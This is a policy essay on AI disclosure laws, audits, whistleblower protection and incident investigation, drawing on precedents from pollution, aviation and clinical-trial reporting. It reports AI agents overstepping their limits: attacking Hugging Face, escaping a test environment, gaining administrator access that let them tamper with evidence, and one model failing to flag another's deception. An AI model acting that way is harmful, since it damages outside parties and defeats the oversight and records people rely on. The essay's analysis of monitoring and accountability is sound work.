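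A ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for AI safety than xAI's case. On 9 November the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, treated the requirements of two California climate laws differently depending on the kind of information they covered. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but found that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, using data a company would have to collect from others or estimate. The other was to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, which call for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

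If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the legally safest duties would be those to publish facts about the developer's own work, such as which tests it ran, what the model scored and when an incident occurred. Most of AB 2013 fits this description, because a developer knows what data it used. A duty to publish how a labelling firm treats its workers, or how much water a cloud company uses, looks more like the duty to report supplier emissions, which the court rejected.

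The part of SB 53 most open to legal challenge is the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, since these are predictions too. California could reasonably reply that the risk comes from the company's own product and that the law lets the company choose its own method. The Ninth Circuit has also suggested, in a 2024 case on social media, that a state may require a company to disclose policies it already has. Still, legislators drafting a new law would be wise to ask for the score, the threshold and the names of the people who approved the release, rather than an opinion on how likely a disaster is. Readers would then lose some of the company's reasoning, which the EU requires and which is often the most useful part.

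Confidential filing might avoid some of this. In the Oregon drug case, as PhRMA's petition describes it, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to all "government reporting requirements" for information about specific products. But that ruling may not last. On 22 June the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view of the case. It does this for only about a dozen petitions a term, and the request suggests that it is considering taking the case, according to Morgan's *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (2026). xAI (2026) filed a brief in the case arguing that compelled speech should usually face strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no limiting principle". The climate ruling is also vulnerable, because one of the three judges would have blocked all the emissions reporting, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit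 Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

California's climate disclosure duties failed partly because the state could have regulated emissions directly. Legislators chose disclosure for AI partly because it seemed a lighter burden than binding safety standards. If companies' legal challenges make disclosure hard to require, legislators will find those standards more attractive, and companies may like them less than disclosure.

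### How heavy is the burden?

The Frontier Model Forum wants duties to be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". Safety groups think the existing duties are far too light. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards". They want the government to write those standards and require independent audits. A rule can be both strict and precise, so the two sides disagree mainly over who decides what counts as safe.

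Nobody has published a good estimate of what the reports cost. Charnock and colleagues do not attempt one, but they expect most of the expense to come from setting up the system, with later reports fairly cheap for companies that already write system cards. If the staff and lawyers cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.015% for one with $20 billion. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its office, but each developer's share should be small.

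The complaint about duplication is fairer, because one serious incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different forms and deadlines. A common form would remove much of this work without weakening any duty or requiring the federal override of state laws that companies want.

The legislature wrote SB 53's thresholds to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The computing threshold already prevents most of that burden, since a small company can't afford 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold mainly relieves well-funded start-ups. For a start-up with $30 million in revenue, the same $3 million would be a tenth of its income but only 1% of the cost of a $300 million training run, and the cost of the run better indicates what the company can afford.

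When California's Department of Technology reviews these definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on computing power is predictable and simple, but hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easy to verify for a listed company, but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A threshold based on what a company spends on training would cover well-funded start-ups while still exempting small ones. Outsiders could check that spending against invoices from the cloud company that rented out the chips.

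## How can outsiders check that a disclosure is true and complete?

An invoice can confirm what a company spent on a training run, but most facts about safety exist only in the company's own records. A disclosure can therefore mislead outsiders in three ways. It may contain a false statement, such as a score the model did not get. It may leave out something important, such as an incident. Or it may accurately report a poor test, such as one where the testers gave up after a day and got a reassuringly low score.

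The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method catches each failure.

| Method | False statement | Omission | Poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit against the company's framework | Good | Fair, if the auditor can search freely | Weak |
| Outside investigation of an incident | Good | Good, if there is a second record to compare | Fair |
| Duty to keep logs | Makes other checks possible | Makes other checks possible | Makes other checks possible |
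| Government testing | Good for test scores | Weak | Good |
| Whistleblowers | Good | Good | Good, if staff recognise the problem |
| Ban on false statements | Deters them | Only if the gap makes a statement misleading | None |
| Subpoena | Good | Good | Weak |

Poor tests are the hardest to catch because nobody has to lie or hide anything.

### What an Illinois auditor must do

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. Mondaq (2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit first. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

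The bill that the Illinois Senate passed requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on what the auditor finds.

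The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and restrict notes and copies. That lowers the risk of a leak, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material failure, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. This assessment is useful because in June 2026 nobody at OpenAI used such power to stop the tests that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the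 state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

The company redacts its own report. Under the Senate's text, officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions", although another clause seems to imply they may hold an unredacted version. If they can't get one, a company could black out the worst finding and the state might not find out without going to court.

The Senate's text also limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor might not have to check whether the company reported every incident. Mondaq describes the enacted audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, which would be much better for catching omissions.

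### Compliance and safety

An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose the framework promises five days of elicitation, the testers do that, and the model scores below the danger threshold. The company passes, even if another five days would have raised the score above the threshold. An auditor assessing safety would ask whether five days was enough, and would repeat part of the test to find out.

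Even checking whether a company followed its own framework can be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

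An auditor who accepts the company's reading of every ambiguous clause will rarely find a violation, but rejecting that reading in effect lets the auditor write the rules. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by publishing clarifications well before the release they affect.

There is a reason to start with compliance, though, since auditors need a standard to measure against and experts don't yet agree on one for frontier safety. As an intermediate step, auditors could assess whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions, which requires technical judgement but no official definition of a safe model.

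### Who will do the audits, and who pays?

Few organisations outside the companies have tested frontier models closely. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. This would take a modest number of people. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months a year, the total would be 20 full-time jobs. But the developers want to hire the people who can do this work, and they usually pay more.

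Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the Senate's text does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor the following year. Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. The firm approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Illinois has not created a similar board for AI auditors.

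Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The effect might be smaller for AI, because the risk from a model is much harder to measure than factory smoke. But Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its Act, and could collect auditors' fees the same way.

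### Investigating an incident

An audit covers a year of a company's work, while an investigation tries to establish what happened in one case. The best example of such an investigation so far is METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face attack.

Wijk and colleagues first had two days at OpenAI and about 285 transcripts, which the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that someone already suspects. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

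To check that this set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If agents missing from the data had produced 10% of it, the sample would almost certainly have included some of their messages. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so an outsider with only one record could not look for gaps in this way.

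The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI staff, but they could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers needed that access because most transcripts were too long for people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and copies of that same model made up about 5% of the attackers. In one case, the model described a plainly deceptive act by another agent without making clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule that out. Future investigators should use a different developer's model for at least part of the work. An open-weight model could run on the company's own computers, so no rival would see the transcripts.

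OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page argues that nobody should call such a report independent, since a company that disliked it could also refuse to invite the researchers again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

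The commenter is right about who had the power but is too dismissive of the report, which contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. The report also states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, though readers have to trust METR on that. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure on investigators, because they would not depend on the company's goodwill for the next invitation.

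The choice of questions limited the investigation more seriously than the redactions did. METR had proposed that investigators ask whether an incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with the researchers covered neither question, and the one about a pattern proved very important in the autumn.

### Keeping the evidence

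Investigators can check a disclosure only against evidence that still exists. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that the agents had broken with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages on the earlier board. This was a normal way to repair software, but it destroyed evidence two days before the agents set up the board they used for the attack.

The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. By 19 July they had administrator access to the system that stored the later board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the records much, but cannot be sure.

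The state laws barely address this. Illinois requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents, and to keep each audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. But neither California nor Illinois clearly requires companies to keep the raw records of their tests and training.

The cost of storage is not a good reason to discard training records. If a training run has 10 million episodes averaging 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and each token takes about four bytes, the text comes to 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Records of tool use and copies of the agents' files would add to this, and the company would have to protect the archive from theft. It would make sense to require companies to store records where agents cannot change them, and to stop deleting relevant records as soon as they open a security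 investigation.

### Testing by governments

A government laboratory can check a company's test result by repeating the test, preferably with some private questions added. If the laboratory gets a much higher score from the same version of the model, the company probably did not try hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities.

Government testers would learn little about incidents, because running a model for a few weeks does not show what it did earlier inside the company. Testers also need access to the model. The EU's AI Office can demand it, but the US federal government depends on voluntary agreements, and neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act gives officials a general right to test a model.

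### Who can speak up?

Employees can expose false or incomplete disclosures because they know which tests the company skipped and which results it left out. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of their state's Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In Illinois, they may also report to the state's emergency agency. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

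Many people who might see a problem fall outside this definition. An engineer who maintains the software that agents use may not count, even if she is the first to notice agents leaving messages in it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's legislators removed contractors from the bill in response to its opponents. The bill therefore does not protect hired red-teamers, data workers or outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices.

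California's general labour law protects every employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a public body. It offers less protection when a company does something dangerous but legal. New York's amended RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law protects some independent contractors and covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety.

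A recent dispute at xAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a disclosure. The company dismissed Devin Kim, an early engineer, in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to colleagues. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that his lawsuit accuses an xAI co-founder, Jimmy Ba, of misrepresenting a model's metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules. If the accusation is true, only an insider was likely to notice the misrepresentation. xAI had not commented when the article appeared, and no court has tested the claim. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed him, so Kim has to rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

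Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called this a pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

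Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. But SB 53 might not have protected the researchers under either account, because its approved recipients do not include journalists or nonprofits like METR. A short list makes sense because a company must be able to stop staff from giving its secrets to anyone they choose. A state could still add accredited outside evaluators, who already work under confidentiality rules, to the list.

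Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The dismissed researchers also warned that their former colleagues had become more reluctant to speak. That reluctance matters for audits too, because auditors depend on staff who feel able to answer their questions.

### Penalties for false statements

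SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about how they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has the same ban and exemption.

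Because the ban covers misleading statements, it can apply to some omissions. A company that announces "our monitors detected every serious incident this year" has misled readers if it left half of its tests unmonitored. But a company that says nothing about monitoring has made no statement to punish. Anthropic's August figure of "less than a factor of 2" is a borderline case, because its own estimate was just below two. The good-faith exception would probably protect such a statement.

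The exception for honest mistakes is sensible because the science is uncertain, and companies would publish less if they could be fined for such mistakes. It also means that a prosecutor needs evidence of what the company knew, usually from internal documents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The clearest example so far of a possible omission comes from California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

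The gap does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may still have been investigating some of them, and no law clearly required it to publish them. But the public record contained only about a third of the cases the company knew of, and readers had no way to know this.

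Even 80 may not be the full number. Outsiders could estimate the total with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose victims and security researchers independently compile a list of 20 incidents, and 16 of them also appear on the company's list of 80. The company's list contains 80% of the incidents outsiders found, which suggests a total of about 100. The real total would probably be higher, because outsiders and the company are both more likely to notice the big incidents.

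The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. A company could truthfully report that its monitors catch escapes within minutes but omit that the run continues after detection. An auditor should therefore ask how long the company took to detect each escape and how long it then took to respond.

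The case relies on two older laws, and neither requires the state to show a catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. To prove deception, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that the company intended to deceive them. That is easier than overcoming the good-faith exception in SB 53.

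The other claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. States have used it against polluters and opioid makers. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim is about the testing itself, so it could succeed even if everything OpenAI published was true. It is the less certain of the two claims because most of the 80 incidents may have harmed nobody, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give harm that has not happened.

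The penalty for unfair competition is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation for each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the maximum total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a deceptive message. A million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant, though a judge could set a much lower figure. This uncertainty gives a company a strong reason to be careful about public claims, and perhaps to make fewer of them.

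OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### Who else can demand answers?

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The 50-page demands also covered promotional material, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Later that month the Commission required testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies that it did not name.

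The Commission can compare what a company knew with what it told customers by collecting both its incident records and its advertising. This should work well against false statements and misleading omissions. It is less suited to catching poor tests, because an accurate description of a weak test isn't deceptive. The Commission has published no findings.

The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it often settles such cases with an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In privacy cases, including those against Google and Facebook, these orders have required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order could require regular independent checks of a frontier developer without a new law from Congress, but only if the Commission had investigated that developer.

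Private groups have much less power to investigate. In November, four nonprofits brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with alleged incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library, citing news reports. If the case survives the companies' early objections, the plaintiffs can request internal documents. Until then, they have little information beyond what the press has reported.

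## Do disclosure duties change how companies behave?

A disclosure can be true and complete and still make nobody safer. To reduce risk, it has to lead somebody to act, or the work of preparing it has to change the company. This could happen in four ways:

- Customers, investors or staff see that a company is careless, and they buy elsewhere, sell their shares or complain.
- Regulators learn enough to step in or to write better rules.
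- Other developers learn from one company's failure before they repeat it.
- A company that must report on something has to look at it first, and its managers may fix a problem they would be embarrassed to describe.

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to give regulators evidence for later policies. By that standard, the law could be worthwhile even if no company behaved differently in its first year. Many supporters also hope it will change how companies behave, and there are decades of evidence from other industries on whether that is likely.

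### Factories and power plants

The US Toxics Release Inventory, which began in the late 1980s, makes large factories publish how much of several hundred chemicals they release each year, but it doesn't limit those releases. When the first figures came out in June 1989, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases later fell by more than 45%.

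*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* explains why the whole fall cannot be attributed to the Inventory. The data cover only factories that had to report, so they offer no comparison with similar factories that did not. At petroleum refineries, the fall in toxic emissions seems to have been largely a by-product of ordinary legal limits on other pollutants.

The Toxics Release Inventory measures releases in pounds, whatever the chemical. The Transparency Policy Project notes that these figures did not help people judge how toxic the releases were, that companies estimated them in different ways, and that the 2004 figures did not appear until April 2006. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when state governments publicised the data, factories released fewer pounds but the risk to health barely changed. A factory that releases 1,000 pounds of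 a mild solvent and 10 pounds of a carcinogen can halve its total by cutting only the solvent. An AI developer that reports a single total for misbehaviour could likewise lower it by fixing only the common, trivial kinds.

Research on greenhouse gas reporting has a better design because it includes a comparison group. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* compares power plants that had to report their emissions with plants that did not, before and after the duty began. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, and those owned by listed companies cut theirs by more. But companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions to the ones that did not report. Niskanen Center's *Public Disclosure Affects Emission Rates at Fossil Fuel Fired Power Plants* estimates that emission rates at those non-reporting plants rose by 25% to 60%.

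Suppose a company produces 90% of its emissions at plants that report them and 10% at plants that don't. If emissions fall by 7% at the reporting plants and rise by 40% at the others, the company's total falls by only 2.3%. A frontier developer could similarly keep its riskiest work in internal models, which never trigger a public report.

Industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% after the government published the data, apparently because managers could compare their plants with competitors'. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no such effect. This is evidence against relying only on self-inspection, and so against relying only on confidential filings that nobody uses.

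### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

Pilots, controllers and others have sent voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the person reports it within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

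Denmark shows how much it matters to protect people who report. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, but also confidential and free of punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

An increase in reports does not prove that flying became safer. No controlled study isolates the effect of the American aviation reporting system, and aircraft, warning instruments and training improved over the same decades. Reports also help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in about three years when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come too close near Reagan National Airport. The regulator already had these records but had left the helicopter route open.

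Like the airlines of 1974, each developer can warn its own staff more easily than its competitors' staff. The Danish result also supports GovAI's proposal to try out safe harbours.

### Clinical trials

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Registration fixes in advance what a trial will measure, so nobody can search the results afterwards for an outcome that looks good. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large, government-funded American trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the public register opened, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later.

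This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. For instance, standard treatments had improved, which left new drugs less room to help. But if registration explains much of the drop, many earlier successes came from choosing the outcome late. This is a good argument for making developers register their danger thresholds and test plans before they test a model.

A duty to publish clinical trial results has worked less well. A 2007 US law generally gives sponsors a year after a trial ends to report its results. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine sponsors about $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

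### Conflict minerals

The nearest precedent for supplier disclosures is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It requires listed companies to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that 67% of companies filing the first reports, in 2014, could not determine which country their minerals came from. None could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

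The law may also have hurt the people it was meant to protect. Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) compared parts of eastern Congo with different numbers of mines, before and after the law. In areas with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. One explanation is that buyers avoided the region's tin, tantalum and tungsten, so armed groups turned to robbery and to gold, which is easier to smuggle.

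AI supply chains differ, but a developer that has to report on the firms that label its data might likewise drop those in poor countries instead of improving conditions there. A narrow duty, such as naming the model that generated a set of training data, is less likely to have this effect because the developer usually knows the answer already.

### Why disclosure fails, and when it works

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2010) makes the best-known general case against disclosure laws. It argues that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people. Companies then comply formally, but the people the disclosures are meant to help do not read them, cannot understand them or have too many others to read. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more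 harm than good".

Critics of disclosure requirements mainly target documents for ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, such as loan papers and website terms. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that these critics go too far by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil tried to explain the difference in *Full Disclosure* (2007). In their account, disclosure works when people can use the information in a decision they already make, at the time they make it, and when the company notices their response and changes. Restaurant hygiene grades are a favourite example. In California, restaurants must post them by the front door, as The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) mentions, so a diner sees the grade just before choosing. (Even here the evidence is disputed. An early study credited the grades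 in Los Angeles with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but a later reanalysis did not support it.)

Frontier AI resembles the areas where disclosure has worked in several ways. Only about a dozen companies matter, so one analyst can compare them all, and each company can compare itself with its rivals. The important readers are experts, so a 200-page system card can be useful even if ChatGPT users never read it, as long as METR, a few journalists and a competitor's safety team do. In Europe, a regulator can also act on what it reads. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore weaker here than for loan paperwork.

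But developers have no agreed unit for danger, not even one as crude as pounds of chemicals, so "low risk" at one company may be "moderate" at another. They also write the standards they report against. Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, contrasts this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* with financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gallagher wants something similar for AI. Defenders of the present approach, such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, reply that the technology changes too fast for officials to settle on the best standards. That is a good reason for officials not to write the tests, but a weaker reason to let companies write their own.

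### Before and after the laws

Twelve companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks, starting in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The laws that followed mostly copied these companies' existing practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that bills mirroring industry practice passed while more ambitious ones failed. The laws' effect on companies is hard to see because those that had already published frameworks did not need to do much more.

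Disclosure duties have led companies to produce new documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and added a statement that it complied. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May covering both SB 53 and the EU code. In late 2025, Wan and colleagues thought the EU code had influenced what companies disclosed but had not yet changed how much.

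OpenAI and Anthropic each now have one document for the law and another for their fuller safety policy. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic's scaling policy is also more detailed than its legal document, which Gallagher calls "significantly thinner". If a state can punish a company only for violating the legal document, the law gives companies a reason to leave their firmest promises out of that document.

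*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how developers' commitments changed, comparing successive versions of frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated them. But the revisions also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in one update by Meta.

Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision would have told readers what changed. In 30% of 392 cases the account did not mention the change, and in another 34% it named the general subject but not what had changed. Companies were less open about weakened commitments, 70% of which readers could not identify, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

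Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those made afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, the rise means little, but there is no sign that the duty to justify changes made them easier to find. Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The proposed remedy is for companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy would provide much of this information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

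### Alleged breaches

Companies broke their own rules before any law covered them. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes one such release. That August, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew) reported this in the week that California's governor signed SB 53.

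The accusations continued after the law took effect. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that its tests of the earlier model applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher thinks this suggests that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

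The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose the same month and was partly about whether the model could work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither case has led to a public penalty under SB 53. A company watching these disputes would learn that an ambiguous promise is fairly safe to make, much as sponsors of clinical trials learned that reporting results late went unpunished.

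### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best-documented case of a published commitment changing a company's conduct, and of the company later revising that commitment. In its assessment of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these on in May 2025. This is Anthropic's judgement of itself, but the filters exist and other companies have built similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar policies within months of the original.

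The policy also promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, and this public commitment may have distorted the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. The thresholds were also harder to apply than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high.

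In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and said it would instead publish reports on overall risk every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. GovAI points out that the old promise already depended on what competitors did. Its researchers disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest explanation was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the reporting.

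The new reports gave METR a claim to challenge in August, when Anthropic put its research speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". But a report cannot replace a pause, because a company can describe an unacceptable risk in detail and carry on. Anthropic's explanation of the revision was also incomplete. Zhu found 86 material changes and judged that readers could not identify 58 of them from it, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

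### The laws or the summer's incidents?

OpenAI changed more after July 2026 than any developer visibly changed because of a disclosure law. The dates help to separate the two causes.

| Change | Date | Disclosure law | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI publish or update frameworks for SB 53 | December 2025 | Main cause | Too early |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | February 2026 | Not the stated reason | Too early |
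| OpenAI publishes its legal framework | May 2026 | Main cause | Too early |
| OpenAI asks California to widen SB 53 | August 2026 | Gave it something to widen | Probable trigger |
| OpenAI publishes its technical account | August 2026 | No US law required it | Main cause |
| OpenAI starts regular reports on misaligned behaviour | September 2026 | No US law required it | Probable trigger |

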